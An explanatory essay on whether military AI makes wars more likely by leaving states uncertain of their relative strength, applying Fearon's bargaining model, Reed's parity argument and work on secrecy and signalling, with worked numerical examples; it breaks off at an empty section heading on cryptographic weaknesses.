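# Whether military AI shifts the balance of power and makes wars without certain victory more likely

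## The claim and the theory of war behind it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones, and attack or defend computer networks. Scholars of international relations and researchers on AI risk disagree about how this will affect the frequency of war. One argument holds that military AI will change the balance of power, meaning the division of military strength between states, and leave governments unsure how strong they and their rivals are, so that some will fight wars they cannot count on winning. The argument draws mostly on a theory that political scientists developed in the 1990s without AI in mind.

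The claim is that AI makes some states stronger relative to others, and that outsiders find this change hard to observe. Rival governments would then form different estimates of who would win a war, and some of them would fight without being sure of victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) presents a recent version of this argument. The paper is mainly about a race between the United States and China to build AI far more capable than any human, but this part of its reasoning also applies to more ordinary military AI. According to the paper, AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so different parties are likely to judge its effect on the balance of power differently. Undetected cyberattacks could add to the error, since a state might enter a confrontation not knowing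 that its rival had already broken into its systems. Two states might then go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, argues that the change is also hard to see because a rival may have almost no way to observe from outside an advance made inside a small datacenter.

An AI-enabled military capability is any military function that depends on AI. Governments described the main ones, and the main dangers, in their submissions to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General:

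- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, where AI searches large data sets for threats
- advice to commanders, and command and control
- uncrewed vehicles and aircraft
- cyber operations, both the detection of intrusions and attacks on a rival's infrastructure
- the production and detection of disinformation
- logistics, maintenance, procurement and training

Autonomous weapons are also on the list, though the report concentrates on the other items. Much of the technology is software inside forces that states already have, and a drone on a runway looks the same whichever program it runs. The governments also worried about deepening technological asymmetries, miscalculation and a lower threshold for the use of force, but this shows little more than that they find the argument plausible.

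### The bargaining model of war

The argument's weak point is its last step, from uncertainty about victory to war. A government that is unsure of winning has an obvious reason not to fight, so the argument must explain how uncertainty could cause wars instead of preventing them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave the explanation that much later work starts from. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes Fearon's approach, the bargaining model of war, as having displaced older theories in widely used textbooks.

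Fearon starts from the fact that war takes lives and money, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war produces. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what kept the states from a deal that each preferred to fighting, not just that one or both expected to gain from the war.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, each side loses 20 whatever the result, and A has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A, on average, and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. These are their reservation values, the least each will accept in a deal rather than fight. Both states prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 80, such as an even split, to war. This set of deals is the bargaining range, and it is 40 wide because the two sides together would lose 40 by fighting.

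In Fearon's notation, the prize is worth 1, state A wins a war with probability *p*, the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, and the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. He measures the costs relative to the stakes, so a war over something trivial has high costs even if it does little damage.

The width of the range depends on the costs of war, not the odds of winning. If A's chance of winning rises to 75%, and both states know it, the acceptable deals now give A between 55 and 95. A gets a better deal, but the range is as wide as before. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more in a settlement, but not the probability of war. The simplest form of the claim about AI therefore fails. If a technology made one state stronger in a single, lasting shift that both sides could see, it would change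 what they concede to each other without giving them a new reason to fight.

Uncertainty about the result gives them no reason to fight either. At 60%, A has a two-in-five chance of losing the territory on top of the 20 it loses by fighting, and a deal is still better than war for both sides. If A's leaders dislike gambling, they will accept somewhat less than 40 to avoid the risk, which widens the range of deals both sides prefer to war. Fearon assumes that leaders are either neutral towards risk or averse to it. He doubts that many leaders have enjoyed such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception.

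Almost no war has a guaranteed winner, so "wars without certain victory" describes nearly all of them. The claim about AI must therefore be the narrower one that AI leads states to fight when, at the same odds of winning, they would once have settled.

The model simplifies by treating each state as a single rational actor. Lake and Wan point out that leaders often have their own incentives, so a war can make sense to a government even when the country would lose more than it could gain. The model also assumes that the disputed prize can be divided. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could cause a war in principle, but he finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

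### Disagreement about the odds

Now suppose the two states hold different beliefs. A thinks it has an 85% chance of winning, and B thinks it has a 60% chance. A wants at least 65 and B wants at least 40, which adds up to 105, but there is only 100 to divide. Both states are optimistic and they cannot both be right, which political scientists call mutual optimism.

| A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that B wins | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Left over for a deal |
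|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 75% | 25% | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| 75% | 60% | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| 85% | 60% | 65 | 40 | −5 |

In the first two rows the states agree about the odds, so their estimated chances of winning add up to 100%. In the last two they disagree, and each percentage point above 100 shrinks the range of deals both would accept by one point. A deal remains possible unless the excess is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 40 here. A small disagreement can therefore rule out a deal when war would do little damage, but not when it would be very destructive.

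In Fearon's historical case, the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to nearly 150%. Japan went to war without expecting certain victory, but its doubts do not explain the war. Russia's confidence explains more. The Tsar's government made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria in the negotiations of 1903 because it thought Japan too weak to dare to fight.

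Such disagreements have several possible sources, and it matters which of them AI makes worse. Leaders may believe their own nationalist rhetoric. Analysts may draw different conclusions from the same facts because the effect of a new weapon on a whole war is too complicated to work out. Or one side may know something the other does not, which is called an information asymmetry. Fearon counts only the last as a fully rational cause, because he assumes that two rational observers with the same information should arrive at the same odds.

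AI could work by either of the last two routes. If only a model's owner has measured its abilities, those abilities are private information. If both sides have watched a targeting system in action but nobody can calculate how much it would matter in a war between great powers, the problem is complexity. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) mentions a precedent for the second route. Before the First World War, British leaders expected to win because of their country's financial strength, and German leaders because of their military technology and strategy. Each side could see the other's advantage, but they disagreed about which kind of advantage decides wars. Governments could disagree in the same way about whether computing power does.

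Fearon suspected that complexity may be the more common cause. If hidden strength mattered greatly, leaders who saw a rival refuse to back down should have concluded that the rival was stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis. If he is right, more openness about military AI would settle fewer disputes than one might hope.

### Private information and commitment problems

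Private information alone does not cause war, because two states that disagree about the odds could compare what they know, agree on an estimate and find the deal. Fearon's first main explanation is that they also have a motive to misrepresent what they know. Weak states gain by claiming to be strong, so rivals discount all claims of strength, including true ones. A state that is strong may also prefer to hide it, because a plan stops working once the enemy knows about it. Japan faced both difficulties in 1904. It had a far better intelligence service than Russia and knew how much its untested army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said so, and explaining how it meant to win would have made winning harder.

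The hidden fact may be a state's cost of war rather than its strength. Return to the first example, where both states agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, and suppose that A does not know whether war would cost B 20 or only 5. B will settle for 20 if its cost is 20, but will hold out for 35 if its cost is 5. A can therefore demand 65, which B will accept in either case, or 80, which B will accept only if its cost is 20. If A thinks there is a 75% chance that B's cost is 20, demanding 80 brings A 70 on average (a 75% chance of 80 and a 25% chance of a war worth 40). That is more than 65, so an A that maximizes its average gain will accept a 25% chance of war. Powell (2006) calls this the risk-return trade-off: the more a state offers, the more likely it is to avoid war, but the less it keeps.

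Hidden costs are still a milder problem than hidden strength. Baliga and Sjöström show that when only the costs are private, some procedure for peace always exists. A mediator can propose a division in proportion to strength, 60 to 40 here, and both sides will prefer it to war whatever their costs. When strength is private, this remedy can fail. Suppose war costs each side 20 and B is either strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance. A believes there is a one in four chance that B is strong. A strong B will not settle for less than 60. But if B could get 60 just by claiming to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim, and A would always be left with 40. War is worth 45 to A on average, so A would rather fight.

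So no bargaining procedure can rule out war between these two states, because claims of strength have to carry some risk, or the weak would make them too. But by Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the unavoidable risk in this example is only a little under 4%, and it disappears once the two sides' combined costs reach 45. Still, the result shows that ignorance about who would win is the kind that would do the most harm if AI increased it. The political scientist William Reed has argued that this ignorance is greatest between states of nearly equal strength.

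Fearon's second main explanation does not depend on ignorance. In a commitment problem, both states can see a deal that they prefer to war, but at least one of them would have reason to break it later, and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon compares one version to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that A has an 80% chance of winning if it strikes first and only a 35% chance if B does. A must then get 60 to refrain from attacking, and B must get 45. The sum is again 105, although the two states agree about every number. Some of the submissions to the United Nations suggest that AI could favour offensive action over defence, which might create such a commitment problem if it also rewarded whoever struck first. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often eliminates the bargaining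 range, but he expects it to narrow the range and make other causes of war more dangerous.

The same difficulty can arise when a state expects to grow stronger. It cannot make a binding promise not to use its new strength to demand a better deal, so its rival may choose preventive war, fighting now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later.

Writers on AI differ over whether it will worsen the problem of private information, the commitment problem, or both. Rendall and colleagues see danger both in conflicting estimates of the present balance of power and in fear that the balance is about to shift. Pruet and colleagues also worry about advances that outsiders cannot see, and add that uncertainty over whether a rival is about to gain an advantage makes preventive war attractive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state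 builds superintelligent AI, and puts more weight on the commitment problem. Evidence that private information was the cause would be governments on the brink of war holding estimates of victory that cannot both be true, whereas governments facing a commitment problem may agree exactly on who would win now and still fight because of how they expect the balance to change.

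## Reed's argument that uncertainty is greatest between near-equals

If private information causes wars, states should fight most often when they find it hardest to judge each other's strength. Scholars can seldom see what leaders privately believed before a crisis, so they need something observable that tends to accompany this uncertainty. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, proposed the distribution of power. He argued that a state is least certain what its rival will settle for when the two are about equally strong (power parity), and that such pairs are therefore more likely to enter armed conflict.

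The article is about states in general, not AI. In 2006 it reappeared as a chapter of *Programming for Peace* (Trappl, 2006), a book on computer-aided methods for preventing and resolving conflicts. The book presented the results of *Artificial Intelligence for the Avoidance of Crises and Wars*, a project of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence whose work included analyzing newswires and building scenarios. Anyone who uses Reed's work to argue that military AI causes wars has to explain how an argument about equal strength applies to new technology.

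### The model and the data

Reed used his argument to judge two older theories. According to balance-of-power theory, in the tradition of Hans Morgenthau, equal strength keeps the peace because states hesitate to attack when they cannot count on winning. "Balance" here means equality, which is narrower than the division of strength in general. According to power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski introduced in 1958, a dominant state keeps the peace and war comes when a challenger catches up. Balance-of-power theory directly contradicts the claim about AI, because it implies that doubt about victory prevents wars.

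The model is an ultimatum game in which a challenger demands a share of whatever is in dispute, and the defender either accepts or fights. If the challenger knows the defender's reservation value, the most the defender would concede without fighting, it demands exactly that. War then never happens, whether the two are equals or one is far stronger, so strength alone cannot make either older theory right. War becomes possible when the challenger is unsure of the reservation value. In Reed's version, as Fey (2015) describes it in *Learning to Fight*, the defender knows the true odds of victory, the challenger does not, and both know the costs of war. War becomes more likely as the challenger's estimate of the odds becomes less precise, if the average of that estimate stays the same.

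To test whether near-equals know less about each other, Reed used two standard datasets. One lists militarized disputes since 1816, which are occasions when a state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The other, from the Correlates of War project, measures each state's material capabilities.

No data set records what leaders did not know, so Reed measured their uncertainty indirectly, by how unpredictable disputes were. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) explains why the two should be linked. Leaders who knew everything that mattered about a rival's ability and willingness to fight would strike a deal, so wars must result from things leaders did not know. A scholar working from public data does not know these things either, and so cannot predict some wars. The scholar's predictions should be worse where leaders know less.

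The statistical method is called heteroskedastic probit. An ordinary probit model gives each pair of states a score based on its characteristics, adds a random error, and predicts a dispute if the total is above zero. It assumes that the errors are equally spread out for every pair. The heteroskedastic version drops this assumption and estimates which characteristics widen the spread, so that

chance of a dispute = Φ(score ÷ spread),

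where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair with a score of −2 and a spread of 1 has a 2.3% chance of a dispute. If the spread grows to 1.25, the chance rises to 5.5% even though the score is the same. Reed concluded that ignorance is greatest near parity and that it makes disputes there more likely. In a companion article, *Information and Economic Interdependence* (Reed, 2003), he used the method on trade, and found that states with close economic ties bargain under less uncertainty and are less likely to clash.

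Reed's argument supports power transition theory's claim, against balance-of-power theory, that conflict is more likely between near-equals. But Reed attributes the danger to the challenger's ignorance, whereas power transition theorists stress the ambitions of a rising state. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because a rising challenger passes through parity. When two states are nearly equal, one often fears the other's future strength, so a cluster of disputes near parity could result from a commitment problem as easily as from private information.

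The case for information relies on the unpredictability of disputes, which is a fragile measure of governments' uncertainty. If two governments both knew about a quarrel that the data leave out, their disputes could look unpredictable to the scholar even though neither government had any doubts. Disputes are also rare, so nearly all pairs of states have scores well below zero, where a wider spread raises the chance of a dispute much as a higher score does. In the example above, raising the score from −2 to −1.6 would also have produced 5.5%. The two effects differ clearly only in pairs for which a dispute is more likely than not, and few pairs are ever in that position. With a score of +1, the wider spread lowers the chance of a dispute from 84% to 79%, while a higher score would raise it.

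### A model with one demand

A simplified model, not Reed's own, illustrates how uncertainty leads to war and why parity matters only indirectly. The prize is again worth 100, and both states know the challenger's chance of winning, *p* (in per cent). The challenger does not know what war would cost the defender, only that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere within *s* of its average.

Suppose the challenger demands *p* + *d*. The defender would keep 100 − *p* − *d* in a deal and expects 100 − *p* minus its own cost from a war, so it accepts if its cost is at least *d*. A higher *d* brings the challenger more if the defender accepts, but more types of defender will refuse. The best choice is to set *d* at half of the defender's highest possible cost minus the challenger's own cost, unless even the defender with the lowest cost would accept more than that. If *T* is the challenger's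 cost plus the defender's average cost, the result is

chance of war = (3*s* − *T*) ÷ 4*s*, or zero if *s* is at most *T*/3.

With an average cost of 15 on each side, *T* is 30, and war becomes possible only when *s* is above 10.

| *s* | Defender's cost lies between | Demand if *p* = 50% | Demand if *p* = 80% | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 and 20 | 60 | 90 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 and 27 | 56 | 86 | 12.5% |
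| 15 | 0 and 30 | 57.5 | 87.5 | 25% |

In the last row, at even odds, the challenger could avoid war for certain by demanding 50. It demands 57.5 instead, because a 75% chance of getting 57.5 and a 25% chance of a war worth 35 average almost 52. In the first row, every possible defender would accept 60, and the small gain from asking for slightly more wouldn't justify the risk of war.

The odds of victory do not appear in the formula for the risk of war. They determine how much the challenger demands, but a challenger with an 80% chance of winning runs the same risk of war as one with a 50% chance. This breaks down at extreme odds, because nobody can demand more than the whole prize. At 95% and *s* = 15, the challenger demands 100 and the chance of war falls to about 17%. In this model, Reed's result is not evidence that doubtful victories cause wars, even though the winner is hardest to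 predict at parity. At even odds with *s* = 5, the winner is as uncertain as possible, yet there is no war. Parity makes war more likely only if it also makes *s* larger.

Parity might make the challenger more uncertain because the same error in judging the defender's strength changes the odds more when the two sides are nearly equal. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that the challenger can judge the defender's strength only to within 20%. If the challenger's strength is 100 and the defender's is between 80 and 120, the challenger's chance of winning is between 45% and 56%. If the challenger's strength is 1,000 against the same defender, its chance is between 89% and 93%. The range is about three times as wide at parity. The size of this effect in real wars depends on how sharply an advantage in strength raises the chance of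 victory, which nobody knows well.

In Reed's model, the challenger is unsure of the odds rather than of the defender's cost. Fey works out a case in which the challenger considers every chance of winning from 0 to 100% equally likely. If war costs each side 15, the challenger demands 85 and the chance of war is 70%. By the same method, a challenger that knows its chances are between 20% and 80% runs a 50% risk of war, and one that knows they are between 35% and 65% runs none. Moderate ignorance about strength is safer here than the same spread of ignorance about costs, because the defenders that refuse are the strong ones and the challenger, which would probably lose to them, demands less.

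Fey also objects to an inference that readers might draw from Reed, that any new information reduces the risk of war. Reed's result holds the average of the challenger's estimate fixed, but new information usually changes the average too. Suppose war costs each side 10 and the challenger again starts out knowing nothing about the odds, so that the chance of war is 80%. It then fights a skirmish, which it is as likely to win as the war itself. If it loses, its estimate becomes more precise and it cuts its demand from 90 to 70, but it now has more reason to think the defender is strong, and the chance of war rises to 84%. If it wins, the chance falls to 67%. The average of the two is about 76%, so the skirmish lowers the risk on average but raises it half of the time. Fey finds that for some costs of war, even a long series of such signals will almost certainly leave the risk higher than at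 the start. The risk disappears only once the challenger knows the odds almost exactly.

The signals could equally come from spies, exercises or other countries' wars. European armies sent observers to the American Civil War, and the air battles over Lebanon in 1982 let outsiders compare American and Soviet aircraft. Fey suggests this explains why tests of the effect of information have given mixed results. One study found little sign that battles end wars by informing the two sides, and another found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty means less conflict.

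### The dispute over mutual optimism

In both models, the challenger can make only one demand and cannot take it back. Real crises have no fixed procedure, and Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that a result from one bargaining game often fails in another. In one case, a small change in the timing of offers removed the risk-return trade-off behind the illustration above. They therefore looked for results that hold under every procedure in which either side can reject a deal and fight. They found that when states are unsure only of each other's costs of war, some procedures always avoid war. When states are unsure of each other's strength and the costs of war are low enough, every procedure carries some risk of war, although an outside country could remove that risk by subsidizing a settlement.

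By this standard, the 25% in the illustration results from allowing only one demand, and better diplomacy could reduce it to zero. This objection applies less to Reed's own model, because the uncertainty there is about strength. The size of the risk in his model still depends on the ultimatum, but when the losses from fighting are small, some risk would remain without it.

A more radical objection is that rational states cannot go to war through mutual optimism at all. Suppose two states can split a prize worth 100 evenly or fight over it and lose 15 each by fighting. Each has a secret assessment of its own forces, equally likely to be good or bad. If only one state's assessment is good, that state has a 90% chance of winning. Otherwise the chances are even. A state with a good assessment that doesn't know its rival's puts its chance of winning at 70%, so it expects war to be worth 55, more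 than the 50 it would get from a split. If both assessments are good, both states expect to do better by fighting.

But suppose that war happens only if both states choose it. A state with a good assessment should then treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence of the rival's strength, since the rival probably has a good assessment too. In that case its own chances are only 50% and war is worth 35, so it should accept the even split. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) proves more generally that mutual optimism never leads rational states to fight when both know that war is wasteful, both must choose war for it to happen, and both can see that it is about to begin.

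Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that the result comes from the second condition, which lets one state impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. A state that expects to do well can simply attack. In their view, the older theory did not explain how beliefs lead to action. The risk-return trade-off provides one explanation, and costly signalling, in which a state takes expensive or dangerous steps to prove its strength, provides another.

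*Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) then examined models in which either side can start a war alone, and concluded that mutual optimism is still neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. In the illustration above, there can be a 25% chance of war even though both states agree exactly on the odds of victory. Mutual optimism is also not always sufficient in the standard bargaining model, where a small amount of it still leaves room for a deal.

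Neither side denies that hidden strength can lead to war, so the dispute does not undermine Reed's main mechanism. It does affect what would count as evidence about AI. Showing that two governments both expected their AI systems to bring victory would not be enough to explain a war between them. Historians would also have to show that the gap between the two estimates was large relative to the losses from fighting, and that neither government took its rival's refusal to give way as a sign of strength.

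### Experiments with known odds

A team that included Reed later tested how people bargain when they know the odds. They put 144 University of Virginia students in pairs and had each pair divide $10. The first player made a demand, and the second could accept it or make a counteroffer, which reduced the pot to $9. If the first player rejected the counteroffer, each paid $2 and a ten-sided die decided who took everything. The first player's chance of winning was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and both players knew it.

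Perfectly rational players with full information should never have fought. The actual players fought in about a quarter of the games, and roughly as often when the odds were lopsided as when they were nearly even. Players with better odds asked for more, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicts. A statistical model in which players sometimes make mistakes, and allow for the mistakes of others, reproduced most of this pattern.

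As Reed's theory predicts, parity did not make fights more common in the experiment when players knew the odds. But the conflict rate was still 25% though no player had hidden strength, so private information cannot be the only cause of conflict. A scholar who saw only the results, and assumed that rational players fight because of private information, would have wrongly inferred that the players were hiding something.

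In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) found that when a mediator proposed a division at the start, the balance of power made no difference to how often players fought. When the players set their own demands, conflict was more likely the more unequal they were, which is harder to reconcile with a general danger at parity. The researchers attribute this to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the other player will do rather than how strong the other player is. Equal players can settle on an obvious deal, an even split, while unequal players have to guess how much inequality the other will insist on or accept. If governments face the same difficulty, inequality reduces the uncertainty about strength that Reed had in mind but adds uncertainty about what the other side will do. Students playing for a few dollars are a weak guide to governments,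 and neither experiment tested hidden strength, so Reed's historical evidence remains more relevant to his claim.

### How scholars measure power

The reliability of the historical evidence depends on how well parity is measured. The usual measure is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's shares of the world's total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Scholars compare two states by dividing one state's score by the sum of both. The result is called the capability ratio, and a ratio near one half means parity. The underlying data vary in quality, with 95% of the energy data coming from identifiable sources but only 44% of the iron and steel data.

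Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested whether the capability ratio predicts who wins a militarized dispute and found that it did barely better than random guessing. They then trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data to produce a new measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which improved on guessing by about ten times as much. The ratio therefore predicted poorly largely because of how the index behind it combines the data. When they replaced the ratio with the new score in 18 other studies, the statistical models fitted the data better in most cases.

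Reed's theory is about the odds of winning, so if the capability ratio is a poor predictor of who would win, pairs that look equal in the data may not have been equal. A defender of Reed could answer that his argument concerns observable capabilities, and that a ratio near one half might still mark the pairs that outsiders found hard to rank. But leaders had better information than a formula that counts steel and people, and there is no reason to assume they were most uncertain where the formula gave a tie.

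Carroll and Kenkel reran a 2008 study by Reed and three colleagues on how well a state's power matches its share of the benefits under existing arrangements. With the better measure they found, contrary to the original conclusions, that conflict is always most likely far from parity, when the state with the smaller share of the benefits is much the stronger of the two. They did not rerun the 2003 article, but a finding about parity that rests on the capability ratio needs the same check before anyone can rely on it.

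The usual alternatives to CINC would not be much better at measuring AI's effect on military power. *The Balance of Power and War*, a course text, describes measures based on gross domestic product (GDP) and on surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus what a country needs to keep its population at subsistence. These count the resources that a state could turn into military strength. If a state improved its targeting software, its scores on these measures and on CINC would not rise until the improvement showed up in its economy or its military budget.

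### From parity to technology

Reed argues that nearly equal strength creates uncertainty, which in turn leads to conflict. Extending this argument to AI requires the further premise that AI either brings rivals closer to parity or makes their strength harder to judge, whatever the balance between them. Whether AI brings rivals closer to parity depends on the states involved. If AI makes strength harder to judge, the argument doesn't depend on parity and uses only Reed's link between uncertainty and conflict. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that AI does make strength harder to judge, because satellites can show a rival's equipment and even the approximate capacity of its data centres, but not which algorithms run there. The essay also concedes that a few spies inside the rival's leading AI project would remove much of the uncertainty.

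Naval forces offer some evidence that a type of weapon can make strength harder to judge. Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) argue that ships are mobile and sometimes stealthy, which makes it harder to tell how strong a state is in a particular place and how much it cares about the outcome there. They found that states that invest disproportionately in sea power face a higher risk of starting disputes. The parallel with AI is reasonable, but ships also let a state fight farther from home, which gives it more occasions for disputes whether or not anyone misjudges its strength. The result therefore supports the premise but doesn't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of greater reach.

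Even if AI increases uncertainty, war becomes more likely only if the increase is large enough relative to the costs of war. In the one-demand model, doubling *s* from 5 to 10 has no effect on the chance of war, while a further increase to 15 raises it to 25%. Reed's evidence also concerns militarized disputes, most of which end without a war, so it cannot show how often extra uncertainty would turn a threat or a border clash into a full-scale war.

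Reed's argument also implies that a technology that makes one side clearly dominant should reduce conflict, because both sides would then know roughly what a war would bring. The weaker side would give up more, perhaps much more, but war would be less likely than at parity. The argument therefore doesn't support warnings that any large AI-driven change in the balance of power makes war more likely. Carroll and Kenkel's reanalysis points to an exception, where the newly dominant state had little under existing arrangements. The period before one side becomes dominant may also be dangerous, since a rival that sees the change coming has a reason to attack first.

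Dominance has this calming effect only if the weaker side recognizes it. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and each side's losses from fighting would equal 15. AI gives one state a 90% chance of winning, but its rival can count only tanks and aircraft, not see the software, and still thinks the odds are even. The stronger state will not accept less than 75 and the rival will not accept less than 35, so no division of the 100 satisfies both.

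## The case that AI makes the outcome of a war harder to judge

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect AI to make such mistakes about relative strength more common. Rich and powerful states can spend more on military technology, but they are not always the quickest to adapt their forces to it. A weaker state that adopted AI well could gain strength fast, and other governments would struggle to tell whether the balance of power was shifting, or in whose favour. Some might wrongly conclude that they could gain from a war. Automated warfare would also have no precedent, so governments would have little evidence for estimating their chances. The paper also warns that automated weapons could turn an accident into a war before anyone could intervene, but its argument about uncertainty concerns wars that governments choose.

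Adoption is harder to observe than purchases. Spies may find out which AI systems a state has bought but not whether its officers can use them well, and the state itself may not know until it fights.

### Three sources of error

AI can distort estimates of victory in three ways:

- A state has a capability that its rival does not know about.
- Both states know about a capability, but nobody has tried it in a war.
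- A state is wrong about how well its own systems work.

These errors can add up. For example, two states, A and B, might be dividing something worth 100. War would cost each of them 15, and without AI they would be evenly matched. A has secretly built a system for planning air strikes that raises its chance of winning by 15 points. B knows that A also has a large fleet of autonomous drones. A expects the drones to add another ten points, while B expects its jammers to stop them. B has bought an AI-run air-defence system that did well in the manufacturer's tests, and expects it to add ten points to its own chances. But A has found a way to blind that system, so it will add nothing.

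| What the estimates include | A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that B wins | Left over for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 50% | 30 |
| A's secret planning system | 65% | 50% | 15 |
| The untested drones as well | 75% | 50% | 5 |
| B's faulty air defences as well | 75% | 60% | −5 |

None of the three errors is large enough to rule out a deal alone, but together they do.

Secret capabilities make governments' estimates diverge because each government knows its own secrets but not its rival's. A careful government would allow for secrets it had not discovered, which B failed to do. If both sides allowed for them correctly, their estimates of their own chances of winning would still add up to 100% on average. But the sum would be higher in a crisis where both had stronger secret programmes than the other guessed, and lower where both had weaker ones. The more a state can hide,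 the more the sum can differ from 100%.

Even without secrecy, untested capabilities can lead two governments to disagree about how a war would go. Without evidence of how well the drones work, each government relies on assumptions, and each has reasons to prefer assumptions that favor its own forces. A has built its war plans around drones, for example, while B has spent its budget on jammers. If both governments made the same guess, even a wrong one, there would still be room for a deal. Experience of earlier wars usually keeps such assumptions in check, but two great powers with heavily automated forces have never fought each other.

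Theories of bargaining generally assume that a government knows its own forces better than it knows its rival's. AI weakens that assumption, because an intruder in a state's networks may know more about their condition than the state does. In the example, A will not correct B's mistake, because B would then repair the air defences. Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI models, and that leaders who overlook such weaknesses may rely too heavily on a model's judgement. They consider miscalculation especially likely in a crisis, when officials have little time and face huge streams of AI-generated data, some of which may be deception by a third party.

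### Why states keep their rivals guessing

Governments could reduce some of these errors by showing each other more of their military capabilities. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain why governments often prefer not to. In their models, two states start with no secrets. Each decides how much to invest in its military, and then they bargain. If the bargaining fails, they go to war, and what each gets from the war depends on what both have built. Across a large class of these models, states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

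In a made-up example, A can pay 5 for an AI system that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, and B cannot see whether A has bought it. B then makes A one offer, and if A refuses, they fight. War again costs each side 15, so A will settle for 60 if it has the system and for 35 if it does not.

If B were sure that A had the system, it would offer 60, but then A could collect the 60 without buying the system. If B were sure that A did not have it, B would offer 35. A would then do better to buy the system in secret, refuse the offer and fight, which would bring it 60, or 55 after paying for the system. Neither belief can last, so A has to be unpredictable. In the only stable pattern, A buys the system about 45% of the time and B makes the low offer 20% of the time. They go to war when B makes the low offer to an A that has the system, which happens about 9% of the time.

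If B could see A's purchases, A would always buy the system, B would always offer 60, and they would never fight. But A averages 55 and B averages 40 with or without secrecy, because the losses from the occasional war equal what A saves by not always buying the system. Neither state would therefore pay for inspections, even though inspections would prevent every war between them.

The risk of war also depends on the price of the system. If it cost A only 1, B would almost always assume that A had it, and the risk would fall below 2%. Cheap software that any state can copy may therefore be less dangerous than an expensive capability whose existence a rival can reasonably doubt. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) describes a further danger of secrecy. In its model, peace prevails if military investment is fully visible, but a state may attack a rival that could be arming undetected,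 even without conclusive evidence that it is.

States do reveal some of their weapons. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024), a report from the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the dilemma of when to do so. A state that reveals a weapon too early lets rivals copy it or design a countermeasure, but one that hides it too long gets no bargaining advantage from it.

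Scholars have disagreed about when states should reveal new military capabilities. According to Jensen, the political scientist Robert Axelrod saw little use in revealing new weapons, because their value lay in surprise during a war. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argued that revealing a capability makes more sense when it is less unique and harder to counter. In 1987, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described how the United States had deliberately revealed capabilities to play on Soviet fears of its technology. These displays worked by making Soviet leaders more uncertain, so revealing a capability does not necessarily leave a rival better informed. Thomas Mahnken considers bluffing a normal tool of such a competition.

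Jensen's report adds a mathematical model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender, which gives three reasons for a state to reveal a secret weapon. The state can do so instead of applying direct military pressure, to restrain a rival that is willing to run high risks, or to make up for setbacks in a smaller war elsewhere that might otherwise have led rivals to think the state weak. In all three cases, revealing the weapon works by changing the rival's estimate of who would win.

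By Green and Long's test, many AI capabilities are poorly suited to being revealed. If a state reveals a flaw that an AI model has found in a rival's network, the rival can repair it. A state can film a drone swarm in flight, but the footage will not show how the swarm would cope with jamming, and the rival knows that states bluff. States will therefore tend to reveal the AI weapons that would still work once rivals knew about them and hide those that would not, many of which are used in cyber operations. A rival that judges only by what it is shown will leave the hidden weapons out of its estimate of the state's strength.

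### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

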